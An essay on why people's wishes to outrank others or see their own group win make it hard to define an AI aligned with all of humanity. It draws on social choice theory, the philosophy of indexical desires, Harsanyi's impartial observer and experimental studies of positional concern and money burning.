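# Preferences for relative standing and group victory as an obstacle to aligning AI with humanity

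## Relative standing, group victory and the problem of acting for everyone

A positional preference is a preference about how one stands relative to other people. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each want to be the richer of the two. An AI working for both could make them both rich, but it could not grant both wishes. However much money it gave them, at most one could be richer than the other. The same problem arises when the members of two nations, faiths or parties each want their own side to win. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, sometimes describe their goal as an AI aligned with humanity as a whole. Conflicting preferences like these make it hard to say what that goal means.

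### Acting for one person

A preference is a comparison between outcomes. Ana, for example, would rather have a house by the sea than a flat in town. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes a person likes better. *If We Succeed*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in the eighteenth century proposed measuring value by an internal quantity he called utility instead of by money. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet a few conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One of the conditions is that anybody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the flat has a utility of 0 and the house has a utility of 1, a cottage has a utility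 of 0.6 when Ana likes it exactly as much as a gamble with a 60% chance of the house and a 40% chance of the flat.

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, since a scale from 0 to 100 would describe the same choices. The theory also doesn't restrict what a person may care about, so Ana's utility can depend on her own wealth or on her wealth minus Ben's.

The dominant view in the field is that aligning an AI with one person means having it satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this view but rejects it. In Russell's version, set out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. This is hard even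 with one person, because people make mistakes. If someone lost a chess game by making a bad move, a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might well conclude that she wanted to lose. But if Ana is the only person whose preferences count, her wish to be richer than Ben poses no special difficulty, because the AI can make Ana richer or Ben poorer.

### Acting for many

Once Ben counts as well, "human preferences" no longer refers to one thing to maximise. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si, 2026) argues that aligning an algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person is a problem of social choice. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's differing preferences into collective decisions. It centres on aggregation rules, which turn those preferences into one ranking or choice.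 Three broad families of rule are adding up utilities, voting and bargaining, and they can give different results even for a trivial decision.

Say Ana, Ben and a third neighbour, Carla, share an empty plot of land. The numbers below are their utilities for each use of it, with 0 for leaving it empty.

| Use of the plot | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | −1 | −1 | 8 |
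| Tennis court | −2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Picnic tables | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Leave it empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding utilities selects the garden because Ana wants it so badly. Of the three methods, only this one gives full weight to how strongly people feel, and it needs a common scale to do so. If the numbers in Ana's column were divided by four, they would describe her preferences equally well, but the tennis court would have the higher total. Somebody has to decide how many of Ben's units one of Ana's is worth, and Ana's and Ben's own choices don't determine the answer.

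Voting needs only each person's ranking. Ben and Carla both put the tennis court first, so it beats every alternative by two votes to one, whatever Ana feels about it. Other voting rules can give other answers. The Borda count scores an option by how often voters prefer it to its rivals, and under it the court merely ties with the picnic tables. (The Borda count matters more to AI than one might expect: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a standard way of training language models on human judgments behaves much like it.)

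Bargaining starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Here that is the empty plot. Ana would refuse the court, Ben and Carla would refuse the garden, and only the picnic tables would leave all three better off than the empty plot would. A drawback is that the outcome depends on what people could do without an agreement. If Ana were free to plant her garden regardless, she would have no reason to settle for picnic tables. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour an approach close to bargaining, in which AI systems follow standards that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed.

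So three people with fixed and fully known preferences get three different answers. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the general point that individual preferences do not automatically add up to a coherent collective will. The neighbours at least have the picnic tables as an option, but when Ana and Ben each want to be richer than the other, no option can satisfy both.

### Wishes about oneself, one's rank and one's side

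The conflict arises because some positional preferences are rivalrous, meaning that one holder can have theirs better satisfied only if another has theirs worse satisfied. Selfish or indexical preferences need not conflict in this way. An indexical preference is one whose content depends on who holds it, because it contains a word such as "I", "my" or "we". When Ana and Ben each say "I want not to starve", they are asking for different things, but enough food satisfies them both. "I want to be the tallest" is also indexical, but it is positional too, and Ana and Ben cannot both get what they want.

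Positional preferences do not always conflict. If everyone in a street wants to be no poorer than the neighbours, equal incomes satisfy them all. Conflict can also disappear when people compare themselves with different groups, as when the best fiddler in one village has never heard of the best fiddler in the next.

A group-victory preference is a preference that one's own group should beat or dominate another, beyond any other benefit this brings. A voter who wants her party in power because it will shorten hospital waiting lists has a preference about waiting lists. She would accept defeat if the other party would shorten them just as fast, whereas a voter with a group-victory preference would still mind losing. People usually express group-victory preferences with "my" or "we", but a Dane can want Denmark to beat Sweden without using either word, and without expecting anyone to think more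 highly of him as a result. These preferences also differ from Ana's wish in scale. One victory can satisfy millions of people at once, because their preferences are compatible, while it disappoints millions on the other side.

Many wishes that look positional are wishes for something else. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Each candidate has reason to want more education than the others, even if none of them cares about being the best educated. Similarly, houses in a sought-after neighbourhood go to whoever can pay the most, so a family that only wants a house there has to want to be richer than the other bidders.

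Offering Ana an equally good house somewhere else could tell the two motives apart. If she only wanted the house, she would stop caring how much money Ben has. If she wanted to outrank him, the offer would not satisfy her. The difference matters to an AI that serves them both, because it can sometimes satisfy the first wish in another way. But if there are only three good jobs for ten people, seven will go without however modest their motives, and Tyssedal points out that narrowing the gaps in education would not create a fourth. The two motives can also produce identical behaviour. An AI that learns preferences from what people do, as Russell proposes, would observe the same bid on the same house in both cases.

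### Scarcity that growth can ease, and scarcity that it cannot

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen argued that people accumulate wealth mainly to rank above others. He called the grading of people by relative worth "invidious comparison", and meant no blame by the term. Since only visible wealth earns esteem, people compete through conspicuous consumption, or spending for display. This contest has no natural end, because people soon get used to each gain and want more. Those below the usual standard of their class live in "chronic dissatisfaction", and those who reach it strain to get further ahead. Veblen concluded that "no general increase of the community's wealth" could come near to satisfying this desire, however fairly it was shared. He granted that people also want comfort, security and power, but claimed that emulation outweighs these motives. He based that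 claim on observation and argument, and survey evidence came much later.

The term "positional good" comes from the economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch divided the economy in two. In the material economy, productivity can keep rising, so goods are scarce only because of current limits on production, and many more people will have them later. The positional economy covers goods whose scarcity lasts longer. Tyssedal reconstructs Hirsch's positional goods as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least for some time.

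Hirsch had several reasons in mind for why the supply of positional goods is fixed. Some limits are physical, since nobody can make more Old Masters. Others come from crowding, as when a little-known tourist destination becomes popular and fills up. And some goods, such as status symbols and the satisfaction of being above other people, please their owners because others lack them. Hirsch called this last kind of limit direct social scarcity.

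He thought that growth would make all of this worse. As people satisfy their basic needs, they turn to suburban houses, leisure land and superior jobs. If access to such a good is open, it gets crowded. If it is for sale, the price rises until only the relatively rich can pay. With jobs, employers screen harder, and candidates spend longer in education to reach positions that once required less of it, even though the number of positions stays the same.

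Some of these shortages can be reduced. A new road relieves congestion, and rewilding produces more nature. But no invention can add top places to a ranking, because those places are, in a phrase Tyssedal quotes from the economist Robert Frank, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic".

Russell's *If We Succeed* considers using general-purpose AI to raise everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States, which would mean lifting world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. This would give billions of people better homes, food and medicine. But an American at the 88th percentile also has the experience of being better off than most other Americans, which nobody would have if everyone lived at the same level. Russell expects finite things such as land and human attention to become relatively more expensive in such a world, as in Hirsch's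 positional economy.

Scholars disagree about how much of Hirsch's argument depends on status. Claassen (2009) places him with Veblen and Frank among economists who trace scarcity to people's quest for status. Tyssedal thinks this reading makes Hirsch's argument too narrow, since competition for a good in fixed supply can be just as wasteful when nobody involved cares about status. Tyssedal has the stronger argument, because Hirsch's own examples include the foreshore, which people want for access to the sea rather than for status. Under Frank's later definition, which most economists now use, a positional good need not be in fixed supply, but its value must depend relatively heavily on comparison with other goods of its kind.

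The goods that cause trouble for an AI that has to serve everyone are a narrower set than either Hirsch's or Frank's. A positional good in this strict sense is valued for the place it gives its owner relative to others, so more for one person means less for another. The definition covers a championship title but not the foreshore. Most goods are only partly positional. In *Note Biografiche*, Donald Hirsch, the economist's son, looked back on the idea after 25 years and used education as an example. Schooling helps people get ahead of each other, but it also makes a workforce more productive, so it is neither zero-sum nor purely positional. Growth can supply the productivity benefit to everyone.

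### The problem reaches AI

By 2010, people discussing "friendly AI" online had noticed that a machine built to give everyone high status could not succeed. Russell later listed "relative preferences and positional goods" among the open problems for machines that act for more than one person, citing Veblen and Hirsch. In slides for a talk, Russell (2019) also suggested giving pride and envy zero weight as a remedy.

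Halpern and colleagues observe that common methods of learning from human feedback treat conflicting judgments as noisy measurements of a single truth. This is reasonable when two raters disagree about whether a summary is accurate, but it fails for Ana and Ben, who may both be well informed and clear about what they want. Asking them more carefully, or asking more people like them, would only confirm that their preferences conflict.

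If many people hold rivalrous preferences, whether "aligned with humanity as a whole" is a coherent aim depends on what it means. If it means giving everyone what they want, it is incoherent, and no amount of wealth or intelligence will change that. Following some aggregation rule can be a coherent aim, but the choice of rule then helps decide whether Ana wins, Ben wins or neither does, so both have a stake in it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, instead stop treating the sum of preferences as the target. They accept that there is no single "humanity" to align with, and would train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, leaving room for values to differ within those limits. Ana and Ben could both accept an honest and competent AI, but that would not settle whether it may help either of them get ahead of the other.

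## How "I" and "we" turn shared wishes into opposed ones

Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both wanted Milan. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant quotes Francis's pledge to Charles, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Only one of them could have the city, though the pledge sounds friendly. Kant was arguing against people who took the desire for happiness to be a moral law because everyone has it. He replied that each person wants his own welfare, which is a different thing for each, and that if everyone treated this wish as a law, it would produce "the extreme opposite of harmony".

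Milan was scarce in the ordinary way, so an equally good city elsewhere might have satisfied the loser. It would not have done so if each ruler had wanted to be the greater of the two. In both cases, the rulers could use the same words, "I want to rule Milan" or "I want to be the greater king", and still be asking for different outcomes, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

### What "I" adds to a belief or a wish

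In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry tells how he once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to check his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No other description of himself explains what he did. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. In another version, he sees himself in a mirror without recognising himself. He correctly believes that the man in the mirror is making a mess, and he speeds up to catch him.

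Perry solves this by separating the state a believer is in from what he believes. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads each to look in their own cart, but each believes something about a different person. Francis and Charles were likewise in the same state of mind, which gave each a reason to send an army to Milan, but they wanted incompatible things.

Perry's examples concern beliefs, but Lewis (1979) argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that desires work the same way. In his story, one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. They know everything about what their world contains, yet neither knows which god he is. They also like their world exactly as it is, and neither minds which god he is. Suppose one of them then starts wanting to be the god on the tallest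 mountain. He now wants to have a property, living on the tallest mountain, but he doesn't want any further fact about the world to be true, because he already wanted all of them. Lewis calls attitudes like this *de se*, meaning "about oneself".

On Lewis's account, Francis and Charles want the same thing after all, the property of ruling Milan, which only one of them can have. Lewis thought that Perry's scheme worked as well as his own but was more complicated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*, examples like Perry's have convinced many philosophers that beliefs about oneself form a distinct category. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have called the whole topic an illusion, and Perry answers in *Revisiting the Essential Indexical* (2020) that many criticisms of his view rest on confusions. The difficulty for an AI remains whoever is right, because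 all sides can agree that each man gets his wish only if he himself rules Milan.

### One wish, two rankings

Many philosophers model these attitudes with centred worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and a centred world is a possible world with one person in it marked. Liao (2014), in *Collective De Se Thoughts and Centered Worlds*, borrows Lewis's comparison of a possible world to a map and a centred world to a map with a "you are here" arrow.

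Lewis credits a version of the idea to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a cat trying to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain two such cats, one safe on the roof and the other in the dog's jaws. Whether the cat wants or fears such a world depends on which of the two cats it is.

As Lewis points out, decision theory needs very little change to accommodate centred worlds. Utilities attach to centred worlds instead of ordinary ones. Let v(w, p) be the value of world w when person p is the marked one. If Ana and Ben have the same indexical preference, they share the function v. But each is the marked person from their own point of view, so Ana ranks worlds by v(w, Ana) and Ben ranks them by v(w, Ben).

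Suppose that each wants to be richer than the other, and let v be the marked person's wealth minus the other person's, in millions.

| World | Ana's wealth | Ben's wealth | v(w, Ana) | v(w, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Ben's utilities are Ana's with the signs reversed, so every change that pleases one displeases the other. World 4 is ten times as rich as World 3 but scores no better.

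If Ana and Ben had each just wanted to be rich, v would have been the marked person's own wealth, which the table also gives. They would still have disagreed about Worlds 1 and 2, but both would have ranked World 4 first. The word "I" is enough to make their rankings differ, but making them opposite requires something more, such as a comparison between the two people or a city that only one can rule.

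A wish that nobody should starve doesn't divide people in this way, because v is the same whoever the marked person is. Lewis compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to be somewhere nice, but everyone would live in the crusader's world, while most people would live outside the snob's neighbourhood.

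The opposition is also less complete when more than two people are involved. If Carla is richer than both Ana and Ben, each of them would move up by overtaking her, so they are allies against her and can start to say "we".

### Which group is "we"?

Liao describes two bands on tour together, New Found Glory and International Superheroes of Hardcore, which have the same five members. International Superheroes of Hardcore has just finished playing and New Found Glory is on next. "We are performing next" is then true of New Found Glory and false of the other band, although the same people are standing in the same place. An arrow pointing to that place cannot distinguish the two bands. Liao concludes that if groups have thoughts of their own, the standard versions of centred worlds cannot represent some of those thoughts.

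People also belong to several groups at once, so a wish that "we" should win does not rank outcomes until someone specifies the group. Suppose Ana is a Danish Lutheran, Ben a Danish Catholic and Carla a Swedish Lutheran, and each wants "us" to win. The table shows the results for each of them in a world where Denmark has prevailed over Sweden and Catholics have prevailed over Lutherans, with 1 for a victory, −1 for a defeat and 0 where the person's group took no part.

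| What "we" picks out | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| My nation | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| My faith | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Our street | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same outcome is a win for both Ana and Ben when she thinks of herself as a Dane, but a loss to him when she thinks of herself as a Lutheran. Her wish in both cases is "I want us to win," and an AI that knew only this could not tell which outcome to bring about for her.

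Sorting people into groups can also let an attacker gain a larger share of the total by harming a rival. Suppose 100 people have 100 units of energy each, and anyone can use 1 unit to destroy 10 of somebody else's. An attacker acting alone ends up with 99 of the remaining 9,989 units, so her share falls from 1% to about 0.99%. If the same people are divided into two equal teams and one team uses 1 unit to destroy 10 of the other's, it keeps 4,999 of the remaining 9,989 units, and its share rises from 50% to about 50.05%. When all sides are the same size, such an attack raises the attacker's share if there are fewer than eleven of them. Someone who only wants a larger share may therefore have a reason to support a war, even though they have no reason to attack one stranger among many.

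### An observer who might be anyone

Kant wrote that the wish for my own happiness can become a law for everyone only if I include the happiness of others. A wish for higher rank can't be extended to others in this way, because it is impossible for everyone to be, for example, richer than everyone else.

*The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) reconstructs a different approach, by the economist John Harsanyi. He imagined an observer who compares societies without knowing which member she will be, and who gives herself an equal chance of being each one. William Vickrey had proposed something similar in 1945, but his observer kept her own tastes and was ignorant only of her income. If she liked gambling and loved being on top, she might recommend a steep hierarchy for everybody. Harsanyi's observer takes on each person's tastes along with their circumstances. She ranks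 pairs of a situation and a person, such as "World 1, as Ben", and economists call such rankings extended preferences. When two pairs contain the same person, she has to follow that person's own preference.

These pairs are much the same thing as centred worlds. Ana always puts the arrow on herself, whereas Harsanyi's observer gives it an equal chance of landing on anyone. For her, the value of a society x with n members is an average:

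V(x) = [v(x, 1) + v(x, 2) + … + v(x, n)] / n

Harsanyi also used this reasoning to get from impartiality to adding up utilities. In World 1, the observer has an even chance of being Ana, with a utility of 2, or Ben, with a utility of −2, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 in World 2 and in the two worlds where Ana and Ben are equal. The observer therefore has no preference about which of them is richer, or about whether they are equal.

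The wish to be first does not always cancel out so neatly. Suppose that a tie is worth 0 to each person, winning is worth 3 and losing is worth −1. A contest then averages 1, so the observer wants somebody to win and doesn't mind who. If winning is worth only 1 and losing is worth −3, the contest averages −1 and she prefers a tie. In effect Harsanyi's method replaces the question of who should be first with the question of whether anyone should be. (Harsanyi himself wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as envy and malice from the count.)

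The answer now depends on how winning compares with losing, and observers probably wouldn't all compare them in the same way. In 1961, Jerome Rothenberg raised the worry that if the observer really enters Ana's state of mind, the observer is no longer the one judging. Harsanyi's version avoids this because his observer only has to work out what she herself would prefer if she were influenced by whatever shaped Ana's tastes. He believed that well-informed observers would all reach the same result, since the same psychological laws apply to everyone.

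Mongin replies that the laws would at most let observers agree in their predictions. They could agree about how satisfied a banker and a shoemaker each are and still disagree about which they would rather be. In Mongin's twist on a fable by La Fontaine, the banker would rather be poor and lighthearted like the shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried like the banker, though neither has misunderstood anything.

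The philosopher John Broome had reached the same conclusion in 1993 by distinguishing the causes of a preference from its objects. The banker's upbringing, for example, may have caused his love of money. But when an observer decides whether she would like to be him, that upbringing is part of what she is choosing, and her attitude to it has its own causes.

Mongin and Broome seem to be right. The two sets of numbers above could belong to two different observers. Both respect Ana's and Ben's preferences for winning over a tie and a tie over losing, yet one recommends a contest and the other a tie. Mongin shows that unless observers agree, Harsanyi's premises yield a separate average for each of them. An impartial observer's verdict on a rivalry then depends on who the observer is.

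The assumption of equal chances can also be questioned. An observer who does not know who she will be has not thereby learned that every possibility is equally likely, and John Rawls saw no objective grounds for assuming so. If she thought she had a 60% chance of being Ana, World 1 would average 0.4 and World 2 would average −0.4, so she would side with Ana. One can insist on equal chances because people deserve equal treatment. Mongin does not object to that as a moral principle, but points out that insisting on equal chances for this reason assumes much of what the argument was supposed to prove.

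This second problem is less serious for an AI, because a developer can require the system to treat Ana and Ben equally without deriving that requirement from anything else. But the developer would still have to decide whose comparison of winning with losing to use.

### Whose values are "my values"?

"My values" is also indexical. It picks out different values depending on who says it, and sometimes on when. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) imagines a man called Fernando who wants to commit now to giving 10% of his pension payments to charity, but expects that once retired he will prefer to give the money to his children. An AI told to act on Fernando's values would need to know whether to follow his present values or his later ones.

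"Human values" is also indexical, though less obviously. If octopuses had become intelligent and built computers before humans did, octopus researchers would now be discussing how to align AI with octopus values. They would mean the values of creatures like themselves, much as human researchers do. So "human values" works rather like "we". It identifies a group by reference to the speaker and does not imply that the group's members want the same things.

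Whom an AI serves therefore depends on whom "I" refers to. If a developer builds a system to do "what I want", it serves the developer. If the system is built to do what the user wants, two copies with the same written goal will work against each other when Ana uses one to outrank Ben and Ben uses the other to outrank Ana. If it is meant to serve everybody, someone has to choose a rule for combining people's preferences, or an observer whose judgment replaces that rule.

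Asking people only for their impartial wishes would not avoid this choice. If everyone says they want the common good, and the common good is whatever everyone wants, their answers are circular. Somebody has to want something in particular, and much of what people want concerns themselves. Alice's brain is connected to her own stomach and not to Bob's, so it would be odd if she cared equally about both.

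*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research group Forethought, considers the simplest subjectivist view of ethics, on which "better" just means "preferred by me". It concludes that a future society could not converge on everyone's current preferences, because each person minds the prospect of their own starvation far more than anyone else's. People's rankings of outcomes do differ in this way, but enough food would still satisfy both Ana and Ben. The essay also mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than a cosmic rival has. No quantity of art would satisfy two such rivals at once.

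Rivals like these may still agree about rules. Everyone at an auction wants to win the painting, but they may all prefer an honest auction to a fight. Kant tests a moral principle by asking whether it could serve as a law for everyone, and "each may bid for the painting" can pass that test although "I shall have the painting" cannot. An AI could run the auction on behalf of both Ana and Ben. If it also advised Ana on her bid, Ben could fairly demand equally good advice, and the painting would still go to only one of them.

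## How strongly people want to outrank others and see their group win

An AI serving everyone could treat rivalrous preferences as a minor problem if they were rare or weak, but making the world richer would do little good if they made up most of what people want. Economists measure concern for standing with the degree of positionality, the share of the value of an extra unit of income or consumption that comes from improved relative standing. Someone with a degree of 0 cares only about how much she has, while someone with a degree of 1 cares only about how it compares with what others have, so a rise in everybody's income is worth nothing to her.

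In the simplest model, the value of an income x in a society with average income a is

x − da = (1 − d)x + d(x − a)

where d is the degree of positionality. The right-hand side separates the value of having more from the value of being further ahead. If Ana's d is 0.4 and she alone receives an extra $100, $60 of its value to her comes from having the money and $40 from her improved position. If everyone else receives $100 too, she keeps only the $60.

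### Choosing between imaginary societies

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 students, staff and faculty at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. Prices would be the same in both, so the second world offered them twice the purchasing power. About half chose the first.

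In the formula above, the first world is worth 50 − 25d and the second 100 − 200d (in thousands), so the first is better for anyone whose d is above about 0.29. People with a d of 0.3 and people with a d of 1 would therefore give the same answer, so this result does not mean that half the respondents cared more about rank than about money.

Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001) used a series of such questions to get estimates in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* They asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild, considering only how content the grandchild would be. In society A, the grandchild always earned 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000) and the average was 360,000. In society B, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 in the first question to 200,000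 in the seventh. A student who chose B at 285,000 but A at 270,000 would give up 15,000 colones, but not 30,000, to put the grandchild above the average, which corresponds to a degree between 0.125 and 0.25.

The average degree for income was 0.40, or 0.45 in a version of the model that compares incomes by ratio. But few students were near the average. About 44% had a degree below 0.125, and 31% chose society B every time.

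Some of these answers are hard to take literally. In the last question, the grandchild earns 83% of the average in both societies and is a third poorer in B. Choosing B makes sense only for someone who cares about the gap in colones, which shrinks from 60,000 to 40,000. In the first question, 22% chose A, although the grandchild's income was the same in both societies and the neighbours were richer in A. They may have been judging the society as a whole, despite their instructions, or have expected life to be better in a richer place. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some students picked a simple rule and stuck to it, either to save effort or because they liked to see themselves as caring, or not caring, about status.

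The same students answered similar questions about particular goods. The figures below use the formula above.

| Good | Average degree | Share of students below about 0.25 | Share above about 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.51 | 33% | 47% |
| Cars | 0.50 | 32% | 43% |
| Income | 0.40 | 48% | 35% |
| Insurance | 0.37 | 51% | 31% |
| Vacation | 0.36 | 51% | 31% |

Houses and cars, which other people can easily see, are more positional in questionnaires than insurance and vacation, but the gap is smaller than economists had assumed. The questionnaire format may shrink the gap because it tells respondents how much insurance everyone has, and in ordinary life few people know how well their neighbours are insured. The gap widened when Alpizar and colleagues excluded the students who gave the same answer for every good.

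The wording of the question also matters. Solnick and Hemenway offered a choice between one week of vacation when others had none and two weeks when others had four. The formula predicts that anyone whose degree is above 0.25 will choose the single week, yet only 20% did, against about half of the Costa Rican students at nearly the same threshold. The two samples may really differ, but giving up half of a short vacation also seems harder than giving up two days out of twenty, and the formula ignores that. In a random sample of Swedes, *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (2007) found income and cars highly positional on average, car safety much less so, and leisure also much less so, possibly not at all. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared most about standing when the question concerned their own attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, neither of which increased production can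 supply directly.

The Costa Rican questions about goods partly rule out the possibility that people want a high relative income only because it lets them outbid others for scarce things, such as the houses and jobs that Tyssedal discusses. The grandchild's employer provided the car or the house as a benefit, and everybody's consumption of other things stayed the same, so the grandchild didn't need to outbid anyone. The average degrees for cars and housing were still about a half. Outbidding could more easily explain the answers about income, since a respondent might doubt that prices would be the same in a society where everyone else was rich.

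How much people care about relative standing also varies from person to person. Women were 15 percentage points more likely than men to be in the group most concerned with relative income, and law students were 19 points more likely than students of technology, natural science and some other subjects. Students with richer parents showed less concern for relative standing. The rich may care less about it, or they may compare themselves with other rich people, which questions about a society's average would miss.

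### When other people's incomes rise or become visible

Hypothetical choices can differ from real ones, so economists have also studied people's satisfaction with their actual lives. Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) used a national survey that interviewed about 10,000 Americans twice, about five years apart. It combined their answers with data on earnings in their local areas, which each had at least 100,000 people. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in the person's own income.

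Taken at face value, this implies a degree of positionality close to 1, far above the Costa Rican average. But people often misreport their incomes, which makes their own income look less important to their happiness than it is, so the true figure is probably lower. Luttmer followed the same people over time, so the association is less likely to be the result of unhappy people moving to rich areas. It was also stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours, as we would expect if they were comparing themselves with those neighbours.

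*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) distinguishes several ways that others' incomes can affect people apart from rank. Richer neighbours may pay for better public services, push up the cost of living, or change what people expect to earn themselves. Using Gallup data, the study found that Americans had better well-being and health when incomes in their own ZIP code were higher, but worse when incomes across the wider metropolitan area were higher. If comparison were the only cause, one might expect the nearest neighbours' incomes to hurt most. Luttmer's areas were larger than a typical ZIP code, so the two studies need not conflict, but his estimate probably mixes comparison with the cost of living and other effects.

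Expectations can even make people feel better when others get ahead. In 1973 the economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a tunnel. When the next lane starts to move, drivers who are still stuck feel better at first because they think their own turn is coming. Claudia Senik later found this pattern in Russia in the turbulent 1990s, where people were more satisfied when others like them earned more. The Russians may have cared about rank as much as Luttmer's Americans did, but cared more about the good news for their own prospects.

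A change in Norway comes closer to isolating the effect of comparison. Norwegian tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so people could look up their neighbours' incomes from home. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020), which used surveys from 1985 to 2013, reports that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. The website did not make anyone's neighbours richer, so the better schools and higher rents that can come with richer neighbours don't explain the result. But the effect may come partly from how neighbours treat people once they know their incomes, and not only from people learning where they stand. The percentages also measure how much existing gaps grew, and do not show that Norwegians became less happy on average.

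In an experiment at the University of California, people seem to have minded being behind their coworkers more than they enjoyed being ahead. David Card and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of employees about a website that listed their coworkers' pay. Those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more inclined to look for other work, but those who earned more became no more satisfied.

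People also compare themselves with others when they spend. In *Habits and Envy*, Drechsel-Grau and Schmid (2013) followed American households from 1999 to 2009 and found that households spent more when people they saw as richer spent more. The researchers attribute this largely to envy, though a family may also spend more because its richer neighbours have pushed up the price of houses near good schools. In experiments with real purchases, Alex Imas and colleagues found that people would pay more for a good when others could not have it.

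In *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, the economist David Friedman uses migration as evidence that people don't care only about relative income. People who move from a rich country to a poor one usually rise in relative position, and those who move the other way usually fall, yet Friedman's impression is that far more people move from poor countries to rich ones. If they cared only about relative income, they would have little reason to move. This counts against a degree of 1 for most migrants, but it doesn't show that their degree is low, because incomes in the richer country may be several times higher and many migrants go on comparing themselves with the people they grew up with.

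### Paying to make others poorer

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested rivalry with real money. They recruited 116 people, mostly students, and seated them in groups of four behind screens. Each person earned money by betting, but two in each group received larger stakes and an extra gift because their surnames came first in the alphabet. After the betting, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Everyone could see how much the others had. Each player could then secretly pay to destroy, or "burn", other players' money, at between 2p and 25p per pound destroyed.

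Most players (62.5%) burned other players' money, which someone who cared only about their own money would never do. On average they destroyed almost half of each person's earnings. The price made little difference, although Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25p to deter almost everyone. Few players seem to have misunderstood the rules. Among those who received an extra spoken explanation and whom the researchers judged to have understood the rules, 58% still burned money.

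Players usually burned at least as much of the richest person's money as of the next richest's, and so on down. This makes more sense as an attempt to narrow the gaps between players than as an attempt to climb the ranking. If the four players have £5, £6, £11 and £12, the poorest could move up a place most cheaply by destroying just over £1 of the £6. The poorer players also cared whether someone had won money by betting or received it as a gift, so part of the burning looks like a protest against unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* similarly distinguishes resentment, which includes a moral complaint, from envy, which does not have to. It adds that envious people often find a moral complaint to justify their feelings, so their stated reasons may not show which of the two they feel.

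Another explanation is that players burned others' earnings because they expected others to burn theirs. In a later experiment, reported in *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions. That player could not lose anything to others' burning, so players had less reason to retaliate in advance. Almost half still burned, and they eliminated about 23% of the others' earnings.

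Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, removed retaliation by letting only one member of each pair burn the other's money. Of 184 players who had less than their partner, 35% paid to do so. For some pairs a computer set the amounts at random, and for others the amounts depended on how fast each person could click a mouse for a minute. If people burned because of unfairness, they should have burned less when the partner had earned the money. They burned about as often, and those who did burn destroyed roughly twice as much. This is evidence against the fairness explanation, but it is weakened because the rewards did not depend on effort alone. A player who could burn received at most €16 however well they clicked, while their partner could receive €32. Players could at most make the two amounts equal, so the result shows that some people dislike being behind,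 but not whether they want to be ahead.

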